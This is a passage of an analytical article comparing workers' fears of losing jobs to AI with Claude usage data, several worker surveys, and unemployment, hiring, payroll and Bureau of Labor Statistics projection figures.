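The industry figures in the Boston Fed study match Claude usage less closely. For each industry where Bracha and colleagues report both figures, the table shows the share of workers who worried about losing their own job and the share who expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry.

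| Industry | Worried about their own job | Expected layoffs or fewer workers in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer services | 23% | |
| Leisure services | 21% | |
| Firm services | 15% | |
| Trade, manufacturing and transportation | 3% | 65% |
| Educational services | 2% | 30% |

The low figure for education matches the April report's remark about teachers, and firm services would include many office jobs in which people use Claude. But leisure services is near the top, which it shouldn't be if worry simply followed Claude usage. The category usually means hotels, restaurants and entertainment, and cooks and bartenders have an observed exposure of zero.

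One reason for the mismatch is that an industry includes many occupations. A hotel chain employs booking agents and accountants as well as cooks. Some leisure workers may also be thinking of kiosks that take orders, or other technology that Claude data don't cover.

The sample is small, too. If 50 of the workers were in leisure services, 21% would be about ten people, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 12% to 34%. If 80 were in education, the interval for that industry would be about 0.5% to 8%. Leisure workers were probably more worried than education workers, but the order of the top three industries could be due to chance.

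Differences by education level fit more easily with exposure. In the Anthropic Public Record, Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more likely to worry about job loss than those with a high school education or less. Anthropic concluded that the workers most worried about displacement are those whose work overlaps most with what people ask AI to do. The data don't fully support this, because the question wasn't limited to the respondent's own job and many respondents didn't have a job. The Boston Fed study did ask about people's own jobs. In December 2024, none of its respondents with a doctorate or professional degree said they were worried. A year later, 14% of those with doctorates and more than 11% of those with professional degrees did.

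### What the Economic Index Survey adds

For the June report, Anthropic linked the survey answers to up to 20 of each person's Claude sessions from mid-May to early June. It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, so the results describe fairly regular users. Only 12% of them were women.

Reported exposure rises with observed exposure, but it measures only what people think AI can do. Someone can believe that AI could do most of her tasks without expecting to lose her job, perhaps because she thinks her employer will give her other work or that customers want to deal with a person.

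The survey also asked workers how much of their work AI would be able to do in a year. Almost 6 in 10 chose a higher band than they had for the present, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. The expected increase was about the same at every level of observed exposure. Software engineers and construction managers, for example, started from different levels but expected similar progress. So if workers in exposed occupations are more worried, it is probably not because they expect AI to improve faster in their field.

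People in lower-income countries and people early in their careers gave higher estimates of what AI could do in their work, and they were also more worried about losing their jobs.

The June report's charts compare exposure with what people think AI can do, but not with how likely they think they are to lose their job. Anthropic has answers to both questions, so it could run the structured test it called for in April. With 9,700 people, comparing the more exposed half with the less exposed half could detect a difference of about 2 percentage points in the share who expect to lose their job.

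Anthropic launched the survey as a monthly one, but the June findings appear to be the only results so far. In mid-November 2026, the Anthropic Economic Index page still listed its last update as June 26, and the economics team's featured posts in late November didn't include results from a new round.

### Do people who use AI more worry more?

The surveys seem to contradict each other on this question. The table shows five comparisons between people's outlook on jobs and either their use of AI or its effect on their work.

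| Source | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April report | How far AI had sped up or slowed down people's work | Perceived job threat was high among people whom AI had slowed down; among the rest it rose with the speedup |
| Hartley and colleagues | Hours of AI use per week, among people who use it at work | The perceived chance of losing the job to AI rose by 3.2 points for every ten extra hours |
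| Bracha and colleagues | Agreement with feeling more productive at work since the introduction of AI | 6.4% worried about their job among those who strongly disagreed, 21.2% among the neutral and 6.1% among those who strongly agreed |
| Anthropic, Public Record | Daily AI use at work and no AI use at all | 54% of daily users and 70% of non-users worried about job loss in general |
| Anthropic, June report | Share of Claude sessions in which people handed over whole tasks | Those who delegated more were more optimistic about pay and job security |

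**Speedup and productivity.** The U-shaped April result and the hump-shaped Boston Fed result conflict less than they appear to, because the low ends of the two scales describe different people. The lowest ratings in the April report came from people who had tried AI and found that it slowed them down. In the Boston Fed study, the 47% of the sample who strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive had hardly handed any tasks to it, and Bracha and colleagues suggest that their work is difficult to combine with AI. The comparable group in the April report is the people who reported no change in speed, and their worry was also relatively low.

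The people AI had slowed down may have more in common with the neutral group in the Boston Fed study, who used AI for some tasks but saw little benefit. About 19% of this group said they had faced new and unmanageable work expectations since AI was introduced, compared with 2% of those who strongly disagreed and 9% of those who strongly agreed. Employees have good reason to worry about disappointing an employer who expects AI to double their output.

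The two studies' findings conflict only for people who benefit a lot from AI. In the April report, these people worried more than those with smaller speedups, while in the Boston Fed study they were among the least worried. Only 6% of the Boston Fed sample strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive. If the analysis included 700 workers, that would be 42 people, and a 6.1% rate of worry would mean two or three of them were worried. The true rate could be from about 1% to 18%. This group is probably less worried than the neutral group, but the difference could be small.

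The wording could also produce different answers. A translator may finish a text in a quarter of the time and still not feel more productive, because her clients now pay less per page. She would have a large speedup and a good reason to feel threatened in the April report, but might choose the neutral answer in the Boston Fed study. People who strongly agree that they feel more productive are probably also more confident about their work in general, which would make them less worried about losing it.

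In the April report, Claude also extracted both the speedup and the job threat from the same interview. People who talked at length about their work gave Claude more opportunities to find both. Someone who said only that AI was useful and wished for a cure for cancer would probably have neither a large speedup nor a job threat recorded. This could make worry appear to rise with speedups even if speedups had no effect on it. Bracha and colleagues used separate answers to fixed questions and adjusted for income, location, industry, age, education and gender. Anthropic doesn't describe similar adjustments for its speedup chart, so part of the rise could come from programmers, who may report larger speedups and worry more.

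**Hours of use.** Hartley and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that heavier users worry more. They compared people within the same broad occupational group and adjusted for gender, race, age and education. The 95% confidence interval is fairly narrow, at about 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points of perceived risk for every ten additional hours of use a week. But the effect is modest. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, and going from 5 to 15 hours corresponds to an increase in average perceived risk from about 25% to 28%.

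The researchers think workers learn what AI can do by using it. A programmer who watches AI write working code sees that it can do a central part of her job. Worry could also increase use, since a worker who hears rumors of layoffs may spend more time learning to use AI. Hartley and colleagues point out that companies under pressure may push their staff to use AI so that fewer people can do more work. Heavy use and fear of job loss would then have the same cause. The occupational groups are also broad. Computer occupations, for example, include both software developers and help desk staff, so some of the link between use and worry may still come from differences between jobs.

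Hartley and colleagues support their explanation by splitting AI users into a more fearful and a less fearful half and comparing the tasks they use AI for. The more fearful half were more likely to use it for programming (16.9%, compared with 12.8% of the less fearful half) and less likely to use it for writing (33.9%, compared with 48.5%). So about 57% of those who used AI for programming were in the more fearful half, compared with about 41% of those who used it for writing.

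They argue that people who use AI for writing see it as a drafting aid that speeds up their work, while people who use it for programming see it do the work itself. This is plausible, but some of their other results don't fit well. The largest relative difference among the tasks they report is for equipment maintenance, which 9.6% of the more fearful and 5.2% of the less fearful selected, although a language model can help diagnose a fault but can't replace a part. Secretaries and lawyers are both among the occupations that most often use AI for writing, but secretaries see a greater risk. How much of the job is writing, and who is responsible for the result, may matter more than the type of task.

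Careless answers could explain part of the pattern. Someone who clicks through a survey at random will select rare tasks too often and common tasks not often enough, and will tend to give a higher probability of job loss than the many careful respondents who answer close to zero. The more fearful half would then report more equipment maintenance and less writing, as it does here. Hartley and colleagues used attention checks, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

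The June report seems to show the opposite, because people who hand more whole tasks to Claude are more optimistic. But Hartley and colleagues measured use in hours, whereas Anthropic measured the share of each person's sessions that were automated. Someone who only asks Claude to translate two documents a week has a share of 100%, while a programmer who works through problems with Claude for 20 hours a week could have a share of 20%. Worry may well rise with hours of use and fall with the share of sessions that people delegate.

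Anthropic also measured only how the share of people who expected a positive effect on their job security changed with delegation, but people who don't expect a positive effect may expect no effect. If, for example, 40% of heavy delegators expected AI to improve their job security and 20% expected it to reduce it, compared with 25% and 12% of other users, heavy delegators would be both more optimistic and more worried. The share of delegators who expect a negative effect would show whether this is the case.

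The strongest link was with pay and the ability to find a new job. People who delegated more were also more likely to say AI had made their skills more valuable. They may expect to do well even if their current job disappears, which the question about job security wouldn't fully capture.

**Users and non-users.** Daily users of AI at work were 16 points less likely than non-users to worry about job loss in the Public Record, but users saw a greater risk than non-users did in the survey by Hartley and colleagues. This is probably because the first survey asked about jobs in general and the second asked about the respondent's own job. A retired plumber who has never used AI can be very worried about its effect on employment without having a job to lose, and a working plumber may share his view of the economy but feel safe in his own job. Programmers who use AI every day may be enthusiastic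 about it and still see that it could replace them.

Anthropic suggests that experience may help people use AI to augment their work, or may show them its limits. Another reason could be the outlook of early adopters. In Anthropic's data, Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home were less worried about all 20 harms, and Anthropic attributes this mainly to that outlook. Nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early to try or adopt new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Many people who use AI daily only at work could also be early adopters.

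Educated people use AI more and worry more about job loss in general, but people who use AI daily at work worry less. Whatever makes educated people worry more must therefore outweigh the lower worry that goes with using AI.

The surveys also differ in who becomes a heavy user. The heaviest users among people with personal Claude accounts may be unusually keen on AI, while a survey of the whole workforce also includes people whose employers make them use it. Even if using AI had no effect on anyone's fears, enthusiasm would make heavy users look less worried in Anthropic's surveys, and pressure from employers would make them look more worried in the survey by Hartley and colleagues. All five comparisons are between different people, so none shows how a person's worry changes when they start to use AI more.

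### Expecting AI to do more of one's own work

In another Anthropic study, published in October 2026, Sacher and colleagues asked people what they expect AI to be able to do in their own job and what they expect to happen to unemployment. They compared the answers of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff, who build AI and use it every day. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Morning Consult polled 10,980 US adults from an online panel in August, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll in the same month.

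On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their working hours by 2030, while the staff expected 75%. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Daily contact with AI may explain why the staff expect so much more from it, but it doesn't seem to change what they think a given level of AI capability would mean for employment.

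This supports one part of the explanation for the April finding, that people who think AI can do their work also see a danger to jobs, but it isn't evidence that they fear losing their own. Each person made both forecasts, so anyone who expects AI to improve quickly will tend to give high figures for both. Between 12% and 21% of US adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the results for that question. The link may be weaker among people without a firm view of AI.

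The Claude users who delegated most gave high estimates of what AI can do and were optimistic about their own jobs. They may expect unemployment to rise and still think they will be among those who benefit. To find out how common that combination is, a survey would have to ask the same people about AI's share of their work, unemployment in general and their own chance of losing their job.

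## Whether the worry matches job losses and hiring

In its April report, Anthropic tested only whether perceived job threat rises with Claude usage. It did not test whether the worry matches the size of the risk, for example, whether about a tenth of programmers will lose their work to AI if a tenth feel threatened. It also did not test whether the occupations where people were most afraid in December 2025 will later lose the most jobs.

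Each claim can be true without the others. Suppose 12% of 1,000 programmers and 4% of 1,000 teachers say that AI threatens their job. If 1% of the programmers and none of the teachers then lose their job to AI, the level of worry was far too high, but the more worried occupation did lose more jobs. If 4% of the programmers and 12% of the teachers lose their job, the overall level of worry matched the job losses, but the less worried occupation lost more jobs.

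### Unemployment and layoffs

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the top quarter of workers by observed exposure with unemployment among the 30% whose occupations score zero. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households in which unemployed people report their last job. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

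They estimate that they could have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3%, so they would have noticed a rise to 4% that the other group didn't share. Some displacement could still have gone undetected. If 10% of the exposed group felt threatened, and half of those people had lost their job and were still looking for another, the group's unemployment rate would be about 5 points higher, which the survey would easily have shown. If only one in 20 of the threatened workers were in that position, the rise would be half a point, and the survey probably wouldn't have shown it.

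Hartley and colleagues used the same survey to measure how often employed people became unemployed from one month to the next, from early 2021 to November 2025. They compared how this rate changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations with higher and lower theoretical exposure. They converted exposure into predicted adoption, the share of workers expected to use AI at work given their occupation's exposure. For every 10 points of predicted adoption, the monthly rate rose by 0.14 points, from about 1.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.37 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The rate at which people left the labor force didn't change significantly either.

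Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out in the data", which is fair as a description of the overall level of fear. On average, the workers they surveyed saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. That equals a steady risk of about 0.9% a month, nearly the rate at which people now become unemployed for all reasons combined. If AI were already causing losses on that scale, national employment figures would look very different.

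The difference in fear between occupations is harder to dismiss, because the layoff data can't rule out that exposed workers are right to be somewhat more worried than other people. Workers with higher theoretical exposure put their risk at 21% and those with lower exposure at 16%, or about 0.98% and 0.72% a month. If the two groups differ by 10 points in predicted adoption, that monthly gap of roughly 0.25 points is well within the confidence interval. The calculation is rough because people who lose a job sometimes find another before the next monthly interview.

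### Job postings and the choice of exposure score

Companies can also cut back by advertising fewer jobs. Hartley and colleagues analyzed online job postings from February 2021 to February 2025 and found that postings fell by 2.7% for every 10 points of predicted adoption. The drop isn't statistically significant, but the data rule out a drop of more than about 8%.

The result changed when Hartley and colleagues replaced theoretical exposure with Anthropic's observed exposure. With that measure, postings fell by 11% for every 10 points of predicted adoption, a result that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if there were no real link. They conclude that their findings of no effect hold with an alternative exposure measure, but that is true only for layoffs.

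The 11% fall in postings is for every 10 points of predicted adoption, which correspond to about 38 points of observed exposure in the paper's model. Most pairs of occupations differ by less than that. For every 10 points of observed exposure, postings fell by about 3%.

Hartley and colleagues distrust this exception because Anthropic's score depends on what people use Claude for. If companies under pressure to cut costs push their staff to use AI, usage will be highest where hiring was already weak, even if AI did not cause the weakness. The 2023 task ratings avoid this problem because they don't depend on usage.

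The dates strengthen their objection. The score is based on Claude conversations from August and November 2025, at least six months after the postings data end. An occupation in which AI reduced hiring would look the same as one whose workers turned to AI after hiring had fallen.

AI may still have reduced postings, and usage may be a better guide than the old ratings to where AI has changed hiring. But the argument that worry and hiring both follow Claude usage depends on this one result, which is the least secure in the study.

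### Early-career workers

In the April interviews, early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to say that AI threatened their job. Anthropic wrote that this "aligns with past research", and hiring data show that young people in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse than anyone else.

Massenkoff and McCrory measured what share of 22- to 25-year-olds start a new job each month. The rate for jobs in occupations with no exposure to AI stayed at about 2%. For highly exposed occupations it fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates began to diverge visibly in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. The decrease is barely statistically significant, and there was none among workers over 25. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or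 gone back to school. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than whether someone has a job.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, provide stronger evidence from the records of the payroll company ADP. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into fifths by theoretical exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest:

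1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Nearly half of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in other occupations, and much of the rest comes from people companies never hired, so the figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The shortfall has continued to widen, from 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at the companies in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

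Worry and job losses therefore seem to be concentrated in the same group, but they are different problems. Perceived job threat covers people who say that AI is taking over their own role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers left or lost their jobs less often after 2022, and that the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. A 23-year-old programmer who already has a job may be safer in it than she thinks, while a graduate who can't find a first job might not be counted as threatened because he has no role for AI to take over.

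The software developer who feared that companies would use AI to replace junior positions came closest to describing this trend, but that fear counts as perceived job threat only if the developer was junior.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from companies with records going back to 2018. The table shows how the difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds changes when they adjust for other characteristics of the occupations.

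| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Rising interest rates explain little of the gap in these data, and the gap remains without computer occupations or technology companies. Adjusting for education roughly halves the estimate and leaves it only marginally significant, and with all three adjustments it is no longer significant. The smaller estimate after adjusting for education could mean that graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The adjustment could also be removing part of AI's effect, because language models are good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson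 and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as the ends of a range.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, where it wasn't statistically significant. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revised paper, traces most of the difference to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The payroll sample also overrepresents large companies and exposed occupations. The 19% may be accurate for the companies in the sample but too high for the country.

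Part of the decline reverses an earlier boom. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed during the first months of the pandemic, and has fallen by about 30 points since. Relative employment was back at its earlier level by November 2022, so a return to normal can explain about 13 of the 30 points, but not why the decline continued for more than three years afterward.

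Other researchers disagree about AI's role. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note from the group behind the payroll study, summarizes work on both sides:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | Junior employment fell sharply in US companies that adopted AI, compared with those that didn't |
| Tucker | Early-career hiring fell in exposed US industries after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trend may be older |
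| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark shows the same pattern by age, but it is unrelated to whether a company encourages AI use |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior hiring fell in exposed jobs, but remote work can explain it |
| Budget Lab at Yale; Eckhardt and Goldschlag | No sign of an effect on total US employment |
| Johnston and Makridis | Employment rose in more exposed US sectors through 2024 |

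Several of these findings conflict less than they seem to. The studies of total employment agree with the payroll data, which show exposed occupations growing only slightly more slowly than others when all ages are counted. The Danish study is a more serious challenge to the idea that AI caused companies to stop hiring young people, because the decline should then be steeper in companies that encourage AI use. But staff may use AI without encouragement, and a company may hire less because it expects AI to improve.

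The evidence on remote work depends on the data used. Lambert and Schindler used job postings and online professional profiles. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Together, these studies make it fairly likely that hiring of young people has weakened in exposed occupations, but how much of that is due to AI is still unclear.

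### Official projections for engineers and teachers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections for every occupation, which show whether the more worried group is the one it expects to shrink. The table's figures for 2024 to 2034 come from the bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), except those for programmers and teachers. The figures for programmers come from the bureau's *Computer Programmers*, and those for teachers come from O*NET OnLine's *Washington Employment Trends*, which reproduces the bureau's national figures.

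| Occupation | Projected change in employment, 2024 to 2034 |
|---|---|
| Software developers | +15.8% |
| All occupations | +3.1% |
| Elementary school teachers | −2% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.5% |
| Computer programmers | −6% |

In Anthropic's example, software engineers worry more than teachers about losing their jobs to AI. But the bureau expects employment of software engineers to grow about five times as fast as employment overall, and the number of teachers to fall slightly.

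This comparison depends on classing software engineers as developers, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The bureau expects the number of programmers, who have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, to shrink. But there were only 121,200 programming jobs in 2024, compared with about 1.7 million developer jobs. Even if some of the engineers in the interviews were really programmers, the comparison would barely change, because projected growth for the two occupations combined is still about 14%.

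An occupation can shrink without putting its workers' jobs at risk. The bureau projects 27,900 fewer jobs for elementary school teachers after ten years, but it also expects about 91,000 openings a year as teachers retire or move on. Schools could make that reduction without laying anyone off. The decline probably has more to do with the number of children than with AI, so teachers can be right that AI isn't a threat to them even though their occupation is shrinking.

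In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, secretaries who used AI thought they were about as likely to lose their job to it as developers did. The bureau expects the number of legal secretaries to fall by 5.8% and general secretaries by 1.6%, and the number of medical secretaries to rise by 4.2%. If these projections are roughly right, secretaries and developers can't both have judged their risk correctly.

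Recent job counts also look worse for office workers. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in 18 occupations the bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and some types of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs.

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published new projections for 2025 to 2035. It still expects faster than average growth for software developers, but it has lowered the projection to 10%. It now expects about 70,000 fewer developers in 2035 than it had previously expected for 2034. It projects little or no change for kindergarten and elementary teachers. For broad groups, the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) show growth of 7.3% in computer and mathematical occupations and a fall of 4.0% in office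 and administrative ones. These two groups have almost the same average observed exposure, so exposure alone doesn't help much in predicting which one will grow.

Massenkoff and McCrory did find a weak overall relation between observed exposure and projected job growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' score of 74.5% would be projected to grow about 4.5 points less than one with a score of zero. The projections for programmers and developers differ by nearly 22 points, so most of that gap must have other causes.

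Projections are a weak test of whether workers are right about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it assumes technology will progress about as it has in the past and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. If AI improves much faster than earlier technologies did, the projections for developers could be badly wrong. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that past projections got the direction right but were little more accurate than extending existing trends.

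### Why exposed occupations can keep growing

In 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting occupations into categories of AI exposure, with Anthropic's score as one of five inputs. The bureau warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that "exposure does not imply job loss" and that a high category isn't a forecast of decline. This is more cautious than Anthropic's description of the score as a measure of displacement risk.

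One reason for caution is that demand can grow when AI makes work cheaper. Suppose that labor is a company's only cost and that it passes all savings on to customers. The effect on employment then depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand:

new employment ÷ old employment = (new productivity ÷ old productivity)^(elasticity − 1)

If programmers become 25% more productive and the elasticity is 0.5, employment falls by about 11%. If the elasticity is 1.5, customers order so much more software that employment rises by about 12%, even though the programmers' exposure is the same. The bureau expects strong demand for developers partly because companies want more software for AI and robotics, so AI may create more work for developers as well as speed it up.

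The effect also depends on which tasks AI covers. In the Gans and Goldfarb model, AI may not affect employment until it reaches every task in a job. Massenkoff and McCrory also cite Hampole and colleagues, who argue that demand for workers falls less if AI affects only a few tasks. Both ideas could help explain the different projections for programmers and developers. The bureau notes that writing code is not developers' primary responsibility, so AI that writes code would cover most of a programmer's job but leave a developer with plenty of other work.

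Those remaining tasks may also become more valuable. Autor and Thompson argue, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize it, that technology that takes over the simpler parts of a job may reduce employment but raise wages, because the remaining work requires more expertise. Technology that takes over the expert parts may lower wages. A worker could therefore be right to fear AI even if her job is safe, because AI might lower her pay. So far, the payroll records show little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, although they exclude bonuses and stock.

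Whether people use AI to automate or augment their work seems to matter as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by their Claude usage and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell where a larger share of conversations was automated. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a fall of about 10%. They found no such decline with augmentative use, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly with it. This is a problem for observed exposure as a measure of risk, because an occupation can score 50% entirely through augmentative use, which has so far been associated with stable or rising employment.

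### Whether workers are wrong or early

Employment statistics may be too slow to show what workers have already noticed. A company that expects AI to take over some of its work can stop replacing people who leave long before it dismisses anyone. Graduates who have never had a job aren't included in any occupation's unemployment rate, and some stop looking, so they aren't counted as unemployed at all. A freelancer who loses half of his clients still counts as employed. The visual effects artist who told Anthropic's interviewer that his small projects had dried up would not raise his occupation's unemployment rate if he still had some paid work.

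Workers are also fairly good at judging ordinary job risk. In the 2024 New York Fed survey, people gave a 13% chance of losing their job within a year, slightly below the actual rate of 16%, according to Hartley and colleagues. Employers' statements also give workers some reason to take the risk from AI seriously. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and other large companies have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025, and in surveys companies say they expect it to reduce their headcount.

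However, people have seen many ordinary layoffs but few caused by AI. A programmer can learn from using Claude how much of her code it can write, but not how much software her employer will want next year. A company may also find it more flattering to blame AI for layoffs than to admit that it hired too many people. These are good reasons to expect workers to overestimate the risk in occupations where AI is impressive and demand is growing, such as software development.

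Hartley and colleagues say they can't determine whether workers are correctly predicting losses that haven't happened yet or misreading their experience with AI. Their data couldn't settle this because the layoff data stop in November 2025, before any of the two-year forecast periods end. People answered the forecast question between early 2025 and March 2026, so those periods end between early 2027 and March 2028.

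The April interviews are even harder to test as a forecast. The payroll records cover only the six months after them. The gap for young workers kept widening over those months, but it had already been widening for three years, and a reader of the news in December 2025 could have predicted that it would continue. The worry would be evidence of foresight only if it predicted changes that earlier trends don't. For example, if secretaries and paralegals had seen similar job growth before the interviews but secretaries were twice as likely to feel threatened, employment of secretaries should now start to fall behind that of paralegals.
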